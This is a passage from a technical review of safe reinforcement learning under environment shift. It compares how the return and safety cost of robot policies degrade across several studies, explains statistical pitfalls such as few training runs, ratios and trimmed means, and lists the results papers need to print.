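The margin also depends on how the two changes are correlated, so each run's return and cost must be kept paired. The margin shrinks to 0.23 if runs that lose more return also tend to gain more cost (a correlation of 0.5), and grows to 0.39 if they tend to gain less (a correlation of −0.5), as happens when taking more risks preserves return.

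Agarwal and colleagues likewise recommend an interval for the difference when two intervals overlap, and advise against sorting results into significant and non-significant. Researchers in other fields often infer that two effects differ because only one is significant. Scientifically Sound's *Confused interactions* (2019) discusses an audit by Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers that found this mistake in leading neuroscience journals, and says researchers still make it.

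### Too few training runs

The bootstrap can't make up for a very small sample. With three training runs, one resample in 27 consists of the lowest result three times, and one in 27 consists of the highest three times. Each makes up 3.7% of resamples, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest result to the highest. It misses the true median whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it, which happens with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. If results are symmetrically distributed, the median equals the average, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true average only 75% of the time.

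The diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues and *How Much, Then Where* both used three runs per algorithm, and *How Much, Then Where* warns that its intervals are only approximate. In tests on 26 Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from three runs per game were too narrow, though ten runs per game worked well. The ten-run intervals pooled 260 scores across the games, whereas a study of one robot task with ten runs has only ten scores.

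*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives more cautious guidance, concluding that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim and that even 30 may be too few if results are heavily skewed. In one of its examples, about 5% of training runs do extremely badly. A sample of ten runs would include none of these failures about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the bootstrap can't add a failure that the sample doesn't contain.

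Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms 20 times on each of eight tasks. With five runs, the typical margin of error was 22% of the average, which in the running example would be 176 points of return and 4.4 unsafe steps. Testing the same frozen policies before and after the move should cancel some of this variation. Using few runs can also make results look more precise than they are. On two tasks, the margin of error was smaller with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to give similar results.

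Agarwal and colleagues suggest averaging only the middle half of the results to reduce the influence of extreme ones. This is risky when the extreme results are the safety failures. Suppose the policies from eight training runs have costs of 22, 23, 24, 25, 26, 27, 28 and 145 in the new environment. Their average is 40, which exceeds a cost limit of 30, but the average of the middle four is 25.5, which would make the method look safe. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns about discarding failed runs. It also recommends tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that covers a given share of individual policies, such as 90%. These are more useful to someone who plans to deploy a single policy.

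### Differences are safer than ratios

A ratio, such as safety degrading "five times as much" as competence, is unstable when the loss of return is close to zero. Han and Feng's single-simulator policy lost 1.7% of its return while its cost rose by 205%, so the ratio is about 123. It would have been 62 if the return had fallen by twice as much, and −123 if the return had risen by the same amount. All three results are plausible given the variation between runs. In all three cases, the difference between the two percentages is between 202 and 207 percentage points.

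The same problem affects the percentage rise in cost when a policy starts with almost no violations. If cost rises from 0.4 to 1.4, the increase is 250%, but if a repeat of the test had given a starting cost of 0.2, it would have been 600%. Dividing by a cost threshold fixed in advance avoids this, because the denominator doesn't vary between runs.

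## What do other transfer studies show on more than one scale?

Han and Feng report each method's return and cost before and after the move, so readers can compare the changes in both on several scales. Return and cost both got worse for two of the five methods, adversarial training and the policy trained in a single simulator. The table divides return by 92.98, the highest average return among the five policies, because a robot that stands still in this task earns nothing. It divides cost either by 1,000, assuming the usual Safety Gym episode of 1,000 steps, or by the cost threshold of 10.

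| Scale | Adversarial training, fall in return | Adversarial training, rise in cost | Single simulator, fall in return | Single simulator, rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the starting value | 57% | 147% | 1.7% | 205% |
| Percentage of the final value | 134% | 59% | 1.7% | 67% |
| Both as a share of their range | 0.186 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Return as a share of its range, cost divided by the threshold | 0.186 | 1.43 | 0.017 | 1.99 |

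With adversarial training, safety degraded more than competence as a percentage of the starting value, but competence degraded 13 times as much as safety when each change is measured as a share of its range. The two losses are equal if each unsafe step counts as a loss of 1.2 points of return, about 4% of the policy's return before the move.

For the single simulator, the rise in cost is larger in every row, though only narrowly when both changes are shares of their ranges.

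Other recent studies of safe policies in changed environments provide less usable data. Most plot their results without printing the values, or give no results for the original environment.

### Hidden changes in gravity and friction

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* tests two simulated robots, Point and Car, on four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object and driving in a circle. In each episode, the researchers multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors. These factors ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and from either 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the tests. The tests also added two hazards to every task except driving in a circle. The researchers trained each method three times and tested each policy for 100 episodes.

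Their own method adds a shield, a program that can override the policy's choice of action. When the robot is close to a hazard, the shield works as follows.

1. It draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead.
2. It subtracts a safety margin from the predicted distance to the nearest hazard. The margin grows when recent predictions have been poor.
3. It picks at random from the best-scoring actions that still have a positive distance. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest score.

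The researchers prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the allowed rate of prediction failures and ε is the average probability that the shield finds no safe action. They set δ at 2%. If the shield also found no safe action on 5% of steps, the bound would be 6.9%. Extra hazards could raise ε in a new environment, which would weaken the bound. Like SPiDR's guarantee, the bound covers only cost.

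The study plots return against the share of unsafe steps, separately for training and the new conditions. The researchers conclude that their combined method balances the two well. CPO and Saute, a method that tracks how much of its safety budget remains, kept costs low in the new conditions but earned less return. These results compare methods after the shift, so they don't show how much any one method lost.

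Estimating the losses from the charts could be misleading. The training chart averages the last 20 rounds of training, while the other chart uses separate test episodes, so the change in procedure could explain part of any difference between them. The extra hazards also make the new environment more dangerous, even for a policy that handles the new physics perfectly.

The study reports training results for RCPO, one of the standard algorithms. The last column shows the exchange rate implied by comparing percentage changes.

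| Task with the Point robot | Return | Unsafe steps | Points of return per percentage point of unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 16.35 ± 1.14 | 2.50% | 6.5 |
| Button | 8.97 ± 0.56 | 1.69% | 5.3 |
| Push | 0.12 ± 0.15 | 0.63% | 0.19 |
| Circle | 30.78 ± 5.55 | 2.47% | 12.5 |

Percentages make an unsafe step on Circle worth about 65 times as much return as one on Push. Some variation in this rate is reasonable because rewards differ between tasks, but the gap is this large mainly because RCPO barely learned to push. A fall of 0.12 in return on Push would count as a 100% loss, even though return varies by more than that between training runs. With the Car robot, RCPO's return on Push was already negative (−0.09), so a percentage fall is meaningless.

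The cost threshold causes a different problem. The study sets it at zero, so cost can't be divided by it. The DSRL formula avoids this by adding a small constant to both numbers, but the score then depends on the constant. A cost of 25 would score 26 with a constant of 1 and 251 with a constant of 0.1. Classifying policies as safe or unsafe doesn't help either, because every average cost in the study's training tables is above zero, which means those policies were already unsafe before the environment changed.

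### Two comparisons that are not transfer results

An appendix to the shielding study gives return and cost under two conditions. In one, the physical properties stayed fixed throughout training. In the other, they varied between episodes, and the algorithms received their values. The results therefore don't show performance before and after a transfer. For the Point robot, total return across several algorithms was 25.87 with fixed properties and 16.49 with varying ones. Total cost was 18.0 with fixed properties and 38.41 with varying ones.

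Here too, whether return or cost appears to have worsened more depends on the denominator. Return was 36% lower and cost was 113% higher in the varying condition than in the fixed condition. As percentages of the varying condition's values, the same differences are 57% for return and 53% for cost, so return appears to have worsened slightly more.

However, the algorithms trained separately in each condition. The results therefore show that learning was harder when the physics varied, even for an algorithm that was given the values, but not what would happen to a policy that trained with fixed physics and was then moved to new conditions. The policies trained in each condition are closer to the reference policies discussed earlier.

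The same study reports that adding its safety term to PPO-Lag improved cost violations by as much as 520%. This figure is relative to the final value, since cost can't fall by more than 100% of its starting value. In the relevant table, the share of unsafe steps on Circle fell from 13.38% to 2.15%, a fall of 84% relative to the starting value or about 520% relative to the final one. Return fell from 30.90 to 26.07, a fall of 16% relative to the starting value or 19% relative to the final one. Dividing by the final value therefore makes the gain in safety look six times as large but makes little difference to the loss of return.

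### When a shift can go either way

The researchers also tested a two-legged cheetah that earns reward for running but incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. They scaled 14 properties, including friction, the lengths of body parts and the gearing of the motors, by factors of 0.7 to 1.3 in training and 0.4 to 0.7 or 1.3 to 1.6 in the tests. They plotted only averages over these test conditions.

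Averages can mislead when a shift can make the robot faster or slower. Suppose a policy runs at a steady 1.9 metres per second, just below a limit of 2.0. Weaker motors slow it to 1.5 in half of the test environments, and stronger motors speed it up to 2.3 in the other half.

| Test environments | Change in average speed | Unsafe steps out of 1,000 | Which degraded more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker motors | −21% | 0 → 0 | Competence, on every scale |
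| Stronger motors | +21% | 0 → 1,000 | Safety, on every scale |
| Average of both | 0% | 0 → 500 | Safety, on every scale |

If return is proportional to speed, the gain in one half cancels the loss in the other. Cost violations don't cancel, because staying well below the limit in one environment doesn't offset exceeding it in another. On average, the robot therefore appears to have stayed competent and become unsafe, but in half of the environments it stayed safe and became less competent. Reporting results for the two halves separately would show this.

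### Policies that adapt after the move

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that can improve in a new environment without further training. The agent's neural network stays fixed but takes the history of earlier episodes as input, so the agent can choose better actions in the next episode.

In the simplest task, the agent searches a 9 × 9 grid for a goal. It can't see the goal or the obstacles, and each step onto an obstacle incurs a cost of 1. In one example there are 25 obstacles. During training, they tend to be near the centre, where the agent starts. The probability of placing an obstacle at distance x from the centre is proportional to e^(−αx), where α is positive. In the tests it is proportional to e^(αx), so obstacles cluster near the edge. With α at 0.5, a corner square is about a tenth as likely to be chosen as a square next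 to the centre during training, and about ten times as likely in the tests. The goal's likely position shifts outwards in the tests in the same way.

This shift could worsen either return or cost. An agent that stays near the start would meet fewer obstacles but rarely find the goal, so both its return and its cost would fall. An agent that searches the edge would be more likely to reach the goal but would cross more dangerous ground. Moeini and colleagues prove that the training and test layouts stop overlapping as α grows without limit. This shows how unfamiliar the new layouts are, but not whether they make it harder to earn reward or to stay safe.

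The agent also receives a cost budget, which is its threshold. Moeini and colleagues sampled 100 budgets for each kind of task: from 1 to 10 on the grid, from 10 to 50 for robots searching for a hidden goal, and from 0 to 5 for robots running under speed limits. The speed tasks used limits that did not appear in training but were within the training range, so these tasks are a milder test.

Their method, SCARED, trains the agent to maximise

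total return − λ × total overshoot,

with overshoot measured separately in each episode. If three episodes cost 12, 8 and 4 against a budget of 10, only the first incurs a penalty, of 2λ. The algorithm then raises λ because the worst episode was over budget.

The study plots return and cost for successive episodes in the test environments. Its main results don't include the training layouts, so they show how well each agent recovered after the move but not how much it lost. The rule for results that hold on every scale also applies to recovery. If return rises and cost doesn't fall, the agent has regained more competence than safety.

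With SCARED, return rose and cost fell. The main rival method imitates the learning histories of a standard safe algorithm. When it controlled robots searching for a hidden goal, its return improved but its cost did not fall, so it regained more competence than safety. When it controlled a four-legged robot under speed limits, its return fell and its cost rose over successive episodes. The values are not printed, so it is impossible to tell which worsened more.

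As in DSRL, averaging over budgets can hide violations of the tightest ones, but Moeini and colleagues also plot results for each budget.

That second chart shows total return over all episodes but cost from only the worst episode. SCARED kept nearly all episodes within budget, which is stronger evidence of safety than a low average would be. But total return and highest cost respond differently to a rare failure. Suppose an agent normally earns 10 points per episode at a cost of 5, and in one episode out of 20 it earns nothing at a cost of 50. Total return falls by 5%, from 200 to 190, while the highest cost rises by 900%. Average cost rises by only 45%, from 5 to 7.25. A study that compares total return with highest cost will therefore make safety look more fragile whenever failures are rare and severe.

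### A simulator that is too optimistic

Tangri and Calliess designed Dejavu, a test of whether a policy trained in simulation is safe enough to use in a real system. They compared it with other methods on three tasks: running under a speed limit of 3.21 metres per second, reaching a goal among 16 hazards, and crossing a 4 × 4 frozen lake without stepping on icy tiles. They ran all three in software, using one simulator in place of the real system and a second, inaccurate one for training. They trained each method 20 times on each task, far more often than in most of the studies discussed so far.

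Dejavu estimates a new policy's cost without running it, using episodes recorded by an older policy already known to be safe. Suppose the old policy takes a risky shortcut 20% of the time and the new one would take it 30% of the time. Each recorded shortcut gets a weight of 1.5 (0.3/0.2), and each safer choice gets a weight of 0.875 (0.7/0.8). If a shortcut costs 1 and a safer choice costs 0, then 100 recorded decisions that include 20 shortcuts give an estimated cost of 30 for the new policy.

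Chance variation in the recorded episodes can make the estimate too low, so Dejavu calculates an upper limit on the true cost and approves the new policy only if that limit is within the threshold. Researchers can check the limit as often as they like while data arrive. Each test has a small allowed chance of approving an unsafe policy, and these chances add up to 7.5% over an unlimited sequence of tests. The starting policy has a separate allowance of 2.5%, so the chance that any policy ever put into use exceeds the threshold is at most 10%, provided the method's assumptions hold.

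The same recorded episodes could also be used to estimate return, since the weights depend only on the two policies' choices. A researcher could then estimate both losses before using the new policy. Tangri and Calliess use the method only for cost, and extending it to return would need care. In a long episode the weights multiply and a few can become very large, so they cap them. A cap can only lower the estimated cost, which makes the new policy look safer than it is. If rewards are never negative, the cap would also lower the estimated return, making the policy look less competent. Both errors would bias the comparison towards finding that competence degraded more than safety. Tangri and Calliess assume the cap never takes effect and provide a way to check this from the data.

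For each task, the study plots reward and cost in the real system, along with the share of training runs whose current policy exceeds the threshold. Dejavu stayed within its guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. SPiDR was also safe, but its reward was lower and its penalty needed tuning for each task. CPO earned the most reward and often broke the limit, but it trained directly in the real system, so its violations are not evidence about transfer.

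The charts don't include each policy's results in the training simulator, so the size of either loss is unknown. The direction of the change in cost is known only because the researchers made the training simulator optimistic, which in their definition means that a policy incurs more cost in the real system than in simulation. They also chose thresholds that restrict the policy, so a rise in cost is likely to matter. This design is a sensible way to test a safety check, but it provides no independent evidence that safety is more fragile than competence, because it makes cost rise while return can rise or fall.

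Even 20 runs are too few to check a 10% failure rate closely. If the true rate were 20%, 20 runs would still produce two or fewer failures about 21% of the time.

### The studies side by side

The next table shows which measure degraded more in each study with some evidence of a change after a move. It uses three scales: percentages of the starting values, shares of the possible ranges, and the DSRL approach, which divides return by its range and cost by the threshold. "Undecidable" means that the published numbers aren't enough to tell which measure degraded more.

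| Study and policy | Percentages | Shares of range | DSRL approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng, single simulator | Safety | Safety, narrowly | Safety | The fall in return is within the variation between runs |
| Han and Feng, domain randomisation | Safety | Safety | Safety | Return rose |
| Han and Feng, SPiDR | Safety | Safety | Safety | Return rose |
| Han and Feng, adversarial training | Safety | Competence | Safety | Both got worse |
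| Han and Feng, their own method | Neither | Neither | Neither | Both improved |
| As and colleagues, SPiDR on a walking robot | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Return fell, and cost stayed within the threshold |
| As and colleagues, domain randomisation on a walking robot | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Both got worse, but only charts show by how much |
| Kwon and colleagues, diabetes care | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | No return or cost for new patients |
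| *Adaptive Shielding* | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undefined | Charts only, with a threshold of zero |
| Moeini and colleagues | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | No results for the training layouts |
| Tangri and Calliess | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | No results for the training simulator |

Checking results against their limits settles a few of the otherwise undecidable cases. SPiDR's policy on the walking robot lost return without exceeding its cost threshold, so competence degraded more than safety on a scale that counts only cost above the threshold. In the diabetes study, seven of the eight algorithms went from meeting both clinical limits to missing both, so competence and safety failed together.

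All five rows with a definite answer come from one study of one task. In three of them, safety degraded more than reward on all three scales. The five policies faced the same robot, hazards and set of new environments, so they are more like one observation than five, and three out of five should not be read as a 60% rate.

The choice of studies is probably also biased. Researchers who propose a safer training method need a test in which ordinary methods become unsafe. A shift that only makes the robot slower would leave their method no safety problem to fix, so they would have little reason to publish the result. The optimistic simulators and extra hazards both make a rise in cost more likely. In Han and Feng's study, the only method that didn't get worse on either measure was their own. This bias doesn't make the results wrong, but the shifts tested are a poor sample of the changes a robot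 might encounter in ordinary use.

Mankowitz and colleagues average their main results over many environments, and Queeney and Benosman score theirs relative to a standard algorithm. These results also don't show how much worse a single policy did after it left its original environment.

### The numbers a paper needs to print

A reader can redo nearly all of these comparisons with a fairly small set of results.

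| Numbers to print | What they allow |
|---|---|
| Average return and cost for each training run, in the original environment and in each new one | Absolute and percentage changes, break-even prices, and intervals that keep each run's results paired |
| The cost threshold | Normalised cost, overshoot and verdicts |
| Episode length and the highest possible cost per step | Cost as a share of its range |
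| The return of a policy that does nothing, and the highest return known | Return as a share of its range, and a check on whether zero is a sensible baseline |

A study of five methods, with three training runs each, tested in one original and two new environments, would need to report 90 averages, which would fit in one appendix table.

The researcher should test the frozen policy in every environment with the same procedure and the same number of episodes. If a shift can go in opposite directions, as with weaker and stronger motors, the researcher should report the results for each direction separately.

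If episodes can end early, the paper also needs to give their average length. Suppose a robot is unsafe on 2% of steps before the move and 3% afterwards, but in the new environment it falls over after 400 steps instead of completing all 1,000. Its cost per episode falls from 20 to 12, so safety appears to have improved. If its return also fell, the episode totals would show competence degrading more than safety on every scale, while the cost per step would show that safety got worse too.
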